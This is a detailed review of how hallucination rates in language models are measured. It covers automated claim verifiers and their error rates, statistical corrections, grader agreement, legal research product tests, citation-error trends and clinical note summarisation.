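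SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE ran five searches per claim and agreed with the majority of three human graders on 84.5% of claims from biographies. SAFE took 28 minutes and cost about 49 cents per answer. *DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) automated the whole procedure for biomedicine. GPT-4o split the answers into claims, and a model connected to web search judged them.

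### What goes wrong at each step

Splitting an answer into claims can remove words that a claim needs. Suppose an answer gives the usual dose of a drug and adds that doctors should halve it for frail patients over 80. If the splitter produces the claim "doctors should halve the dose", a verifier will rightly reject it, but the answer never made that claim. *TriQua* (2026) tests for this by having a judge read the claim alone and look for pronouns and other words that depend on the missing text. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a splitter may also turn examples and hypotheticals into claims, which unfairly lowers the score.

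Splitting too little causes the opposite problem. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that verifiers often passed a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. Showing that a splitter works well is difficult. Seo and colleagues found no significant difference between the number of claims that GPT-4o and a human annotator produced from the same answers, but similar counts don't show that the claims themselves matched.

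The evidence may be out of date, or the search may not find any. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE on claims from long research reports, where the support is often spread across a whole paper. SAFE judges from short search-engine extracts, and it recognised only 40.6% of the supported claims. Its overall accuracy was 55.9%, lower than the score of about 60% it would have got by passing every claim.

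A verifier can also misjudge evidence it has been given. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of New York Court of Appeals decisions and 3,396 short claims to check against them. The best model, a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, judged 97% correctly, though it seems to have written the test claims itself. Overall, the models accepted 4.3% of the claims that a decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it didn't address. They did worst on claims that mentioned a plausible precedent the court had never cited.

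Some of those acceptances are defensible. One decision upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of the state's Vehicle and Traffic Law, and the claim described the offence as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. Demir and Canbaz count "supported" as a mistake because those words don't appear in the decision. But the description is accurate, and a lawyer would probably accept the section number as support. The strict rule makes more sense when the verifier is guessing, because a model that fills gaps with what it learned in training will sometimes be wrong.

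Averaging gives every claim the same weight, even though some errors could do more harm than others. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because they contain specific facts that are rarely open to debate. Medical and legal answers often contain claims that are vague and open to debate.

### The cardiology audit

Evaluations of this kind usually assume the verifier's verdicts are correct, but Masimov and colleagues checked them by hand in their study of 160 cardiology questions. Of these, 100 described patients from published case reports and 60 asked about facts such as thresholds. GPT-5.4 answered the questions. The much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini then split each answer into claims, compared each claim with the five most similar passages from the European guidelines, and marked it supported, refuted or unverifiable. If it refuted any claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer and the check ran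 again, up to three times.

The researchers compared four retrieval set-ups, running each three times on every question, or 1,920 runs in total. Coarse passages kept a table of recommendations whole, while fine passages split it into separate recommendations. Two set-ups also restricted the search to the right guideline or the right section within it. The last column counts distinct errors because the verifier could flag the same error several times.

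| Retrieval set-up | Flags | True hallucinations | Precision | Distinct errors found, out of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse passages | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 42 |
| Fine passages | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 42 |
| Fine, right guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 43 |
| Fine, right section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 47 |

Across all four set-ups, 284 of the 606 flags were true hallucinations, a precision of 47%. Counting every flag as a hallucination would have given about twice as many as the verifier found.

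The verifier's true precision may be somewhat higher. A practising internist confirmed the flags that the first review had marked as true hallucinations, but Masimov and colleagues don't report a similar check on the 235 flags marked as the verifier's mistakes. GPT-5.4, acting as a second judge, upheld 113 of those 235. Precision would rise to about 66% if all 113 judgements were correct, which is unlikely.

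The verifier was also inconsistent. A single run found 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors, depending on the set-up, while three runs together found 71% to 80%. Some of this variation probably came from the answers, because GPT-5.4 seems to have written new ones for each run, and these may have contained different errors.

To estimate how many errors the verifier had accepted, the internist judged 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts. These came from a sample of 300 that GPT-5.4 had re-judged. The internist read all 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed and found three wrong, then read 89 of the other 289 and found two wrong. Weighting each group by its size gives the miss rate, the share of accepted claims that are wrong:

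$$\frac{289}{300}\times\frac{2}{89}+\frac{11}{300}\times\frac{3}{11}\approx 3.2\%$$

At an error rate of 3.2% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%), about 450 of the 14,274 claims the verifier accepted would be wrong, with a range of 95 to 963. By comparison, 284 of its flags were right. All five errors the internist found were near misses, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170.

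#### Errors from correction

Correction fixed 38 of the 59 distinct errors cleanly, but it also introduced new ones. When the verifier wrongly refutes a correct claim, the model has to change it and may make it wrong. In the final answers, 76 claims still carried a flag. Of these, 27 were correct and 49 were errors, 17 of which the correction process had introduced.

Masimov and colleagues conclude that the system cut hallucinated content roughly tenfold, leaving genuine errors in only 1.7% of final answers. That figure counts only errors in claims the verifier was still flagging. The answers had about eight claims each, so if 3.2% of accepted claims are wrong and errors are independent, more than a fifth of answers would contain an error the verifier accepted. The system probably improved the answers, but the audit doesn't establish a tenfold improvement.

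### Correcting the total

Testers can correct a verifier's total if they measure its precision and its miss rate. Suppose it flags $F$ of $N$ claims, with precision $p$ and miss rate $m$. The flags contain $Fp$ false claims and the accepted claims contain $(N-F)m$. Adding these and dividing by $N$ gives

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{F}{N}\,p+\left(1-\frac{F}{N}\right)m$$

In words, the true rate is the flagged share times the precision, plus the accepted share times the miss rate. Take an invented test in which a verifier flags 60 of 1,000 claims, with a precision of 50% and the cardiology miss rate of 3.2%:

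| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Accepted | 30 | 910 | 940 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Half the flags are wrong, but the true rate is still 6%, the same as the share of claims flagged, because the false alarms and the misses happen to cancel out. A buyer who wanted only the overall rate would get the right number, but an editor who changed every flagged claim would alter 30 true statements and leave 30 false ones in place. The corrected figure is also uncertain, since miss rates at the two ends of the cardiology interval would give true rates of 3.7% and 9.3%.

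Min and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in their own results. ChatGPT was better at verifying individual claims than a checker based on the small model LLaMA, but most of its mistakes were passing unsupported claims. It therefore estimated InstructGPT's score at 47.6%, compared with 42.5% from human graders. The LLaMA checker's mistakes went both ways and largely offset each other, so its estimate of 41.1% was closer. But it underestimated the score of Perplexity AI, which had a search engine, at 61.6% compared with 71.5% from human graders.

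Missed errors and false alarms can fail to cancel out in the invented example too. Suppose testers use the same verifier on a better model, which gets only 10 claims in 1,000 wrong. The verifier still catches half the false claims (5) and flags about 3.2% of the true ones (about 32), so the estimated error rate is 3.7% when the real rate is 1%. Applying the formula with the old precision and miss rate gives a worse estimate, 4.9%, because both depend on how common errors are.

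*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that uses sensitivity and specificity instead. Here, sensitivity $s$ is the share of false claims that the verifier flags, and specificity $c$ is the share of true claims that it accepts. If $\theta$ is the true rate, the flagged share is $f=s\theta+(1-c)(1-\theta)$, and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta=\frac{f+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

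Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With $s=0.5$ and $c\approx 0.968$, it recovers the better model's true rate of 1%. But it is very sensitive to small errors in those inputs, and would have returned a negative rate if the testers had estimated the specificity at 96%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a verifier's error rates on one model's answers may not hold for another's, and that the resulting bias grows as $s+c-1$ approaches zero. It is safest to have people check a fresh sample of flagged and accepted claims for each model.

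### Finding wrong citations in legal briefs

Verifiers can also screen court documents before people file them. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a test for this from 1,000 excerpts of American appeal briefs and 300 case summaries written by language models. They chose briefs from before 2022, to avoid AI-written text, and put errors into half of the excerpts. They gave several models tools for searching the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

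| Type of error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case doesn't exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| The case name and reference don't match | 100% | 83.8% |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| The quotation has altered words | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The case doesn't support the statement | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| **All errors (recall)** | **84.4%** | **62.8%** |

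GPT-5's recall, the share of errors it found, was the highest of any model. Its F1 score was only 55.0%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, so the precision follows from the other two figures:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\quad\Rightarrow\quad P=\frac{F_1R}{2R-F_1}=\frac{0.550\times0.844}{2\times0.844-0.550}\approx 41\%$$

About six in ten of GPT-5's flags were false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found fewer errors but had a precision of 76.1%, which gave it the best F1 score, 68.8%.

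Limited access to legal data explains part of these results. Free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers, so a model may be unable to check a page reference. The test also included 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find. GPT-5 flagged 25% of these and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%, apparently treating absence from the database as evidence of fabrication. A verifier connected to a commercial database should handle both problems better. GPT-5 also repeated searches needlessly, and over a third of the misses that Liu and colleagues examined happened because it had used up its 30 steps.

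#### When errors are rare

About a quarter of the citations in this test contain an error, because the researchers wanted plenty of errors to find. Real documents may contain far fewer. When Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT models draft legal documents, the best version got only 1.2% of its citations wrong, though Liu's team defined errors more narrowly.

A verifier's precision falls when errors are rarer, even if the verifier is just as good, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct citations to flag by mistake. If each flag is counted as one citation, GPT-5 raised about 40 false alarms for every 100 correct citations. In a set of 1,000 citations with 20 errors, it would find about 17 of the errors and raise about 390 false alarms, for a precision of 4%. Claude Code would find about 13 and raise about 63 false alarms, for a precision of 17%.

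A verifier with such low precision can still save work. A law clerk using Claude Code would look up 76 citations instead of 1,000 and find 13 of the 20 errors. But the share of citations flagged would be useless as an estimate of the hallucination rate, since GPT-5 would flag about 41% of the citations in a set where 2% were wrong.

### Agreement between graders

Testers often defend a verifier by showing that it agrees with another grader. Raw agreement can be high by chance, especially when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected if the graders' verdicts were unrelated:

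$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 re-judged the 606 flags and 300 of the accepted claims. It upheld 383 flags and 289 acceptances, so it agreed with the first verifier on 672 of 906 claims, or 74.2%. The first verifier had flagged 66.9% of these claims and GPT-5.4 flagged 43.5%. By chance alone, they would both have flagged 29.1% and both accepted 18.7%, which makes $p_e$ 47.8%. Kappa is therefore

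$$\frac{0.7417-0.4780}{1-0.4780}\approx 0.505$$

Flagged claims made up two thirds of that sample but only about 4% of all claims. If the sample had matched the real proportions, the two models would have agreed on about 95% of claims, mostly because both accept nearly everything, but kappa would have been about 0.48. A report of 95% agreement can therefore be much less impressive than it sounds.

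*LAMUS* (2026) reproduces a common scale from 1977 that labels kappa values of 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial and anything higher as almost perfect. These labels are only a convention. Kappa can't show which grader is right, or whether both have made the same mistake.

Human graders disagree more as errors become subtler. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), agreement between graders (kappa) was 0.883 for overt hallucinations, such as invented sums of money, but 0.451 for implicit claims. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) found that a model judge agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Matching human agreement is a reasonable standard, but not a demanding one if the graders often disagree.

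Model judges can also be more lenient than people. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers judged whether sources fully supported 80 claims, and a model gave the same verdict 69% of the time. In 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researcher had rejected. Excluding one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 75%, so unclear writing caused some of the disagreement.

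#### Experts can miss errors too

Huang and colleagues asked specialists with doctoral-level training to check claims in research reports on their own fields, such as public health and control theory. The researchers hid claims they knew to be true or false among the rest, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. About five in six of the hidden claims contained a deliberate error, so rejecting every claim would have scored better. The specialists evidently trusted the reports too much, perhaps because checking one claim properly can take hours.

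The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% after three more rounds in which they reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI agents. Taking another look doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because no specialist corrected a mistake that the agent had also made. The agents' evidence led specialists to correct 22.4% of the verdicts and to change 2.8% from right to wrong. Experts may therefore be better at judging evidence that someone else has gathered than at finding it themselves, at least when they have limited time.

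### Stronger verifiers

Newer models are better verifiers, but they still make mistakes. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 upheld 383 flags, of which 234 were true hallucinations. Keeping only those flags would have raised precision from 47% to 61%, but would have missed 50 of the 284 true hallucinations. *SciTrue* (2026) tested models on scientific claims about tables and figures. Claude Fable 5 scored 97.7 when picking the right item from a pair, but its F1 score was 86.3 when it judged claims one at a time. A verifier in a hospital usually has to judge claims one at a time, which is harder, because it has no correct version for comparison.

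Huang and colleagues built a verifier that reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions. With GPT-5, it reached 87.2% accuracy on the research reports where SAFE scored 55.9%. That comparison favours the new verifier, because the specialists had revised the reference labels after seeing its evidence. On SciFact, an older test of scientific claims, its accuracy rose from 84.6% to an estimated 94.7% after the researchers reviewed its disagreements with the labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) also found ambiguous and mislabelled items in tests of this kind. But reviewing only the disagreements can raise a verifier's score and never lower it, because the review skips cases where the verifier agrees with a faulty label.

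Using several models together should help if they make different mistakes. In Demir and Canbaz's test, only 8 of the 3,396 claims were misjudged by all seven models, but if the models' mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been well below one. As with Goldman's experts, additional verifiers help less when they have learned the same things.

As a second verifier, GPT-5.4 would have caught only about a third of the errors that the first verifier accepted. Masimov and colleagues suggest that a second verifier could catch most of them, since GPT-5.4 disputed three of the five that the internist found. But the internist read every claim that GPT-5.4 disputed and fewer than a third of the others, and the estimate of one third adjusts for that. Disputed claims are still the best place to start, because 27% of them were wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. However, a hospital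 whose cardiologist read only the disputed claims would miss about two thirds of the accepted errors.

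## Measured rates in law

In several of the main tests of legal AI, people graded the answers by hand. This avoids the mistakes of automatic verifiers but limits how many answers a test can cover.

### General models before legal products

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked general-purpose models about American federal cases without giving them documents to consult. In one task, they gave a model the citation and year of a case and asked for the holding, the point of law the court decided. Magesh and colleagues summarise the results as average hallucination rates of 58% to 82%.

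For the holdings, Dahl and colleagues compared two answers from the same model and counted a hallucination if they conflicted. This misses any mistake that a model makes consistently. Liu and colleagues looked up 300 of the generated holdings by hand and confirmed only 42 (14%) as correct. They chose those 300 to test citation checkers, so 14% isn't an estimate for all the answers, but it suggests that comparing answers understated how often the models hallucinated on this task.

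Those models are now several generations old, and they relied on what they had learned in training to answer questions about cases that few people write about. Their results are weak evidence of how accurate a product is when it searches a legal database first.

### The Lexis and Westlaw test

Magesh and colleagues ran the first systematic test of such products in the spring of 2024. They used 202 questions in four groups.

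| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Practice questions for the bar exam |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case showing that government negligence can violate due process |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the opinion in *Candela Laser Corp. v. Cynosure*? |

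The researchers took 40 questions from existing collections and wrote or adapted the other 162. They preregistered the questions on 22 March and pasted them one at a time into Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI over the following month, then into Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May. They also gave the questions to GPT-4 without any documents. They coded every answer by hand for correctness and groundedness.

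| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | about 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 18% | 175 words |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three. The comparison shows some benefit from retrieval, but the prompt told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have led it to guess when it would otherwise have abstained.

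Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate mainly because it rarely gave a complete answer. Among complete answers, nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's contained a hallucination, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and 21% of Lexis+ AI's.

Magesh and colleagues point out that Westlaw wrote the longest answers, which gave it more chances to say something false. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words instead of 219 and made errors at the same rate per word, its hallucination rate would have been

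$$1-(1-0.17)^{350/219}\approx 26\%$$

Length could therefore explain about half of the gap between 17% and 33%. It can't be the only factor, because Ask Practical Law AI gave the shortest answers and still did badly when it gave a complete one.

The products were most accurate on false-premise questions, and Lexis+ AI and Westlaw often corrected the user, so these questions don't explain the high hallucination rates either. Hallucination was slightly more common on questions about a particular place or time, but it was also common on ordinary bar exam questions.

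#### Why the products went wrong

The products listed the documents they had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could work out likely causes for each hallucination. A hallucination could have more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to find the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Use of an authority that doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
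| Faulty reasoning about the sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's most common problem was search. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Westlaw more often found useful documents but misread them, which a better search engine wouldn't have prevented. One answer gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*, which was that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has not thereby got back part of the loan money. Westlaw also wrongly described Nebraska's highest court as having reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

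Westlaw also repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. One answer gave an exception to a rule about courts' powers in wording that appeared only in a Missouri decision further down in the search results. The Missouri Supreme Court had overruled that decision on the same point. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system wrote its text first, added citations afterwards, and left out any case that Westlaw's citation service had marked as bad law. If so, a feature meant to protect lawyers from bad citations removed the citations that would have warned them that these rules came from overruled cases.

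Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, so they don't present their hallucination rate of 17% to 33% as the rate for everything lawyers ask. They set out to check the claim that retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, and their test shows that it had not. The figures describe the products of spring 2024, but people still quote them as current. For example, UNC Law Library's post *Handling Hallucinations* (June 2026) gives them in the present tense.

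### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. Magesh and colleagues instead tested Ask Practical Law AI and compared it with LexisNexis's main research tool. The legal technology site LawNext reported that critics called this unfair because Ask Practical Law AI couldn't search the case law that many questions required. The study also quoted a Thomson Reuters executive as saying that retrieval cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero", but the executive was talking about AI-Assisted Research, which the researchers hadn't tested.

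One critic, Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker, asked the Westlaw tool one of the study's questions, why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*. Ask Practical Law AI had answered as if she had dissented, but the Westlaw tool correctly answered that she had not.

Thomson Reuters said that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was the right tool for this work and gave the researchers access to it. A follow-up by LawNext reported that the product "did not fare well", since it hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI. The critics were still right that the choice of product mattered. The Westlaw tool gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it gave false ones nearly twice as often because it attempted many more questions.

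LexisNexis objected on other grounds. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that the researchers had never contacted the company, that they had defined hallucination more broadly than it did, and that its own analysis showed a much lower rate. Magesh and colleagues note that neither company had offered clear evidence for its claims. An internal figure is hard to assess without knowing which questions were tested and how hallucination was defined.

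Pfeifer also said that an upgrade released in late April 2024 fixed many of the problems, which may well be true. Hand coding takes so long that a vendor can usually say it has fixed many of the problems by the time a careful test is finished, which is a good reason for vendors to allow repeated testing. LexisNexis's terms of service prohibited automated queries, so the researchers had to enter every question by hand.

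Thomson Reuters wanted the industry to help set benchmarks and definitions. Vendors know how customers use their products, so they could help make the test questions more realistic. But Magesh and colleagues warn that vendor-led audits of facial recognition and hiring software missed serious problems. They would prefer professional organisations or other third parties to run the tests.

### The Vals comparison with lawyers

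In the next large test, *VLAIR* (October 2025), Vals AI gave vendors more control by evaluating products only with their consent and letting them withdraw before publication. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Hastings supplied 200 questions on American law, with reference answers. Vals AI later dropped one question because of an error in its wording.

In July 2025 Vals AI put the questions to three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and to ChatGPT, which could search the web. Lawyers from an American firm answered the same questions using any resources except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians then graded each answer without being told who or what had written it.

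Accuracy counted for 50% of the final score. Authoritativeness, the quality of the cited sources, counted for 40%, and appropriateness, which covers clarity and presentation, for 10%. Vals AI's *Alexi* (2025) gives these results:

| | Accuracy | Authoritativeness | Appropriateness | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexi | 80% | 75% | 70% | 77% |
| Average of the AI products | 80% | 73% | 68% | 76% |
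| Lawyers | 71% | 68% | 60% | 69% |

ChatGPT also scored 80% for accuracy, but its sources were weaker, and its authoritativeness score was 6 points below the average for the specialised products. Web search seems to have been enough to find the right answer in most cases, but not always the best authority for it.

#### What 80% accuracy means here

Graders gave each answer up to three points. An answer got two if it reached the correct conclusion but had minor errors or omissions, one if its faults made it unreliable, and zero if it was wrong or missing. An accuracy score of 80% therefore means that answers averaged 2.4 points, not that 80% of them were right.

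Many sets of answers could produce that average. One product could score 80% with four fifths of its answers perfect and the rest worthless, and another with 40% perfect and 60% containing a minor fault. The second product would probably be safer to use, yet it could have the higher hallucination rate under Magesh and colleagues' coding, because any false statement counts.

Scoring by points also affects the comparison with lawyers. One question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations and trade associations. The lawyers answered briefly, with little about the exceptions, and scored 18%, while the AI products explained the exceptions and scored 80% to 100%. Overall, the lawyers got fewer zeros than the AI products, so they were less likely to be completely wrong or give no answer. Some of the products' zeros came from technical failures, including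 four questions on which Counsel Stack returned nothing.

The lawyers did better than the AI products on questions that depended on professional context. One question was about remedies in California when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognised this as a securities question and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some treated it as a real estate question.

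Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points where they did better. Those figures would imply an overall gap of about 21 points, three times the gap in the table. At least one of these figures must come from a different calculation, so the overall scores are a better guide.

#### The missing products

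Neither Lexis+ AI nor Westlaw appears in the results. According to LawNext, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis chose not to take part and didn't say why. A third large vendor, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the test wasn't designed for enterprise tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public.

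A right to withdraw can bias the published average upwards, since vendors with poor scores have the most reason to withdraw. Vals AI also discloses that at least one of the remaining participants was its customer. The blind grading offers some protection against favouritism, but it doesn't correct for missing results.

#### Why the two tests can't be compared

Alexi's 80% and Lexis+ AI's 65% come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show that Alexi is better or that legal AI improved by 15 points in a year. The tests had no product in common. Magesh and colleagues gave no partial credit for an answer with a minor error, and their "accurate" category also required sound citations, which Vals AI scored separately. They chose questions likely to be difficult, while Vals AI asked law firms for typical ones.

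Vals AI also told the products where to look, with instructions such as "Search federal case law to answer this question." This removes a source of error that was common in the earlier test, where products chose the wrong jurisdiction. Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

The only sound way to measure progress would be to test current products on one of the earlier question sets and grade the answers by the original method. Magesh and colleagues kept half of their questions private for future tests like this.

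### Invented citations in drafted documents

Liu and colleagues (June 2026) measured change over time by giving the same task to successive models. They wrote 92 prompts for legal documents like those in which courts had found invented citations, and gave them to eight ChatGPT models that were released between late 2023 and late 2025 and had each been the default for free users. They looked up more than 8,000 case citations in CourtListener and Westlaw, and counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if its name and reference didn't match.

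| Model | Hallucinated citations |
|---|---|
| Early GPT-3.5 models | about 25% |
| Best GPT-4o version, mid-2024 | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% |

The rise from 1.23% to 6.57% is too large to attribute to chance ($p=0.001$), but it doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.1 knew less law. The GPT-3.5 models mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations, while the median for one GPT-4o version was 105. Newer models also included more citations in each document. Citing obscure cases may make an argument better tailored, but it also makes wrong references more likely and harder for the reader to spot.

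The documents averaged about 11 citations each. If errors were independent, about 13% of documents of that length would contain at least one bad citation at an error rate of 1.23%, and about 53% would at a rate of 6.57%. Errors probably cluster, which would lower both figures, but GPT-5.1's documents may have had more than 11 citations.

These rates are lower bounds on citation errors, because a real case cited for something it didn't say passed the check. They cover a much narrower set of errors than the 17% to 33% for research products, which includes false statements and unsupported citations in whole answers. The experiment shows that progress can reverse, but it doesn't give the current rate, because OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.1.

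### Japanese and Chinese law

Models may do worse on legal systems with less text to learn from, and on the less familiar sources within a system. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, had three older models answer 21 essay questions, each under three kinds of prompt, for 189 answers in total. A law graduate then checked every mention of a statute or precedent.

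Of 441 mentions of precedents, 295 (66.9%) were hallucinations, compared with 381 of 2,575 mentions of statutes (14.8%). Statutes probably appear far more often in the training text.

The results also show how a low rate can reward a model for citing very little. These are the figures for answers to the bare question, without sample answers or statutes in the prompt:

| Model | Mentions of law | Hallucinated | Correct mentions per answer | Average exam score |
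|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 681 | 34.7% | 21 | 29.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 144 | 14.6% | 6 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 103 | 11.7% | 4 | 16.2 |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest hallucination rate of the three models tested and received the highest marks from the law professors who graded the essays. It cited much more law, both real and invented, than GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus. None of the scores is good, since a candidate who scores below 25 out of 100 fails outright. Adding sample answers and the relevant statutes to the prompt lowered o3's hallucination rate to 22.8% and Claude 3 Opus's to 5.1%, but barely changed GPT-4o's. The study relied on one annotator, and all three models are now out of date.

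Zhou and colleagues (September 2026) tested more recent models on deliberately hard questions about Chinese law, and even the best agent made a mistake in 89.0% of runs. Legal mistakes, such as giving the wrong deadline for an appeal, occurred in nearly every run that required an open-ended case analysis and in 82% of runs on questions of legal knowledge. Criminal procedure was among the worst subjects, at 95%. Legal theory was the best, at 65%, perhaps because it has fewer deadlines and article numbers to get wrong.

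An agent's design mainly affected mistakes in working method. Among runs that reached the right answer, the share with such a mistake ranged from 7% to 85%, depending on the model and the software that directed it. The share with a legal mistake stayed between 61% and 78%. Better planning and use of search tools therefore seem to improve agents' working method without much improving their understanding of the law.

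The 89% may also be too high because a language model judged the runs. Legal experts agreed with 86.9% of the judge's decisions that they checked. The judge could miss real mistakes as well as flag false ones, but a single false alarm is enough to count a flawless run as containing a mistake. If 20 kinds of mistake could apply to a flawless run and the judge wrongly flagged each of them independently 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

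### Court filings

Invented citations also turn up in real cases. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material, usually fake citations. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal AI company Vaquill AI (2026). Most involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). A separate British list contained 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

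These counts can't be converted into hallucination rates because nobody knows how many filings people drafted with AI, or how many citations those filings contained. If the number of AI-drafted filings tripled while the share with invented citations halved, the count would still rise by 50%. Something like this may have happened. Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's rate of invented citations was much lower in late 2025 than in the GPT-3.5 period, yet the number of known filings with such citations kept growing. AI use has certainly spread. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

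The numerator is incomplete too. A case enters the database only if someone notices the problem, a court mentions it in a decision and Charlotin learns of the decision. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin invites readers to send in missing cases, which makes the list more complete but not a random sample. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, published an analysis of the American entries with a warning that its data went out of date almost immediately. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases, so they probably catch a larger share than they did in 2023.

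For the same reasons, the database can't show that lawyers are more careful than people representing themselves, or that American filings are worse than British ones. Researchers also can't use it to rank AI tools, since the most popular tool would probably appear most often even if it were the most accurate. To estimate a rate, they would have to draw a random sample of filings, check every citation and find out which filers had used AI.

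## Measured rates in medicine and finance

Published hallucination rates for medicine range from under 2% to nearly 90%. Much of the spread comes from differences in the tasks researchers set. For example, a model summarising a consultation is given the facts, whereas one asked about an invented blood test has to identify that the test doesn't exist.

### Summarising a supplied record

The lowest rate comes from notes of doctors' appointments. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had a language model write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each on 25 transcripts, producing 450 notes. Two clinicians compared every sentence of each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

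The clinicians found no support in the transcript for 191 of the 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. They marked 84 of these as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so the rate per note is much higher than the rate per sentence. At most 84 of the 450 notes (19%) had a major hallucination, and the share was lower if some notes had more than one.

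Omissions were a bigger problem. The clinicians found 1,712 relevant statements in the transcripts that were missing from the notes, and 286 of these were major omissions, more than three times the number of major hallucinations. The published omission rate of 3.45% looks small because it is a share of all 49,590 transcript sentences, including those with no clinical relevance. The doctor who held the appointment is well placed to catch both kinds of error, but only if they read the note while they still remember the conversation.

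The 1.47% is an average over good and bad set-ups. In one experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. This produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with nine for a prompt that skipped the extraction step. The 54 were 28% of all the hallucinations in the study.

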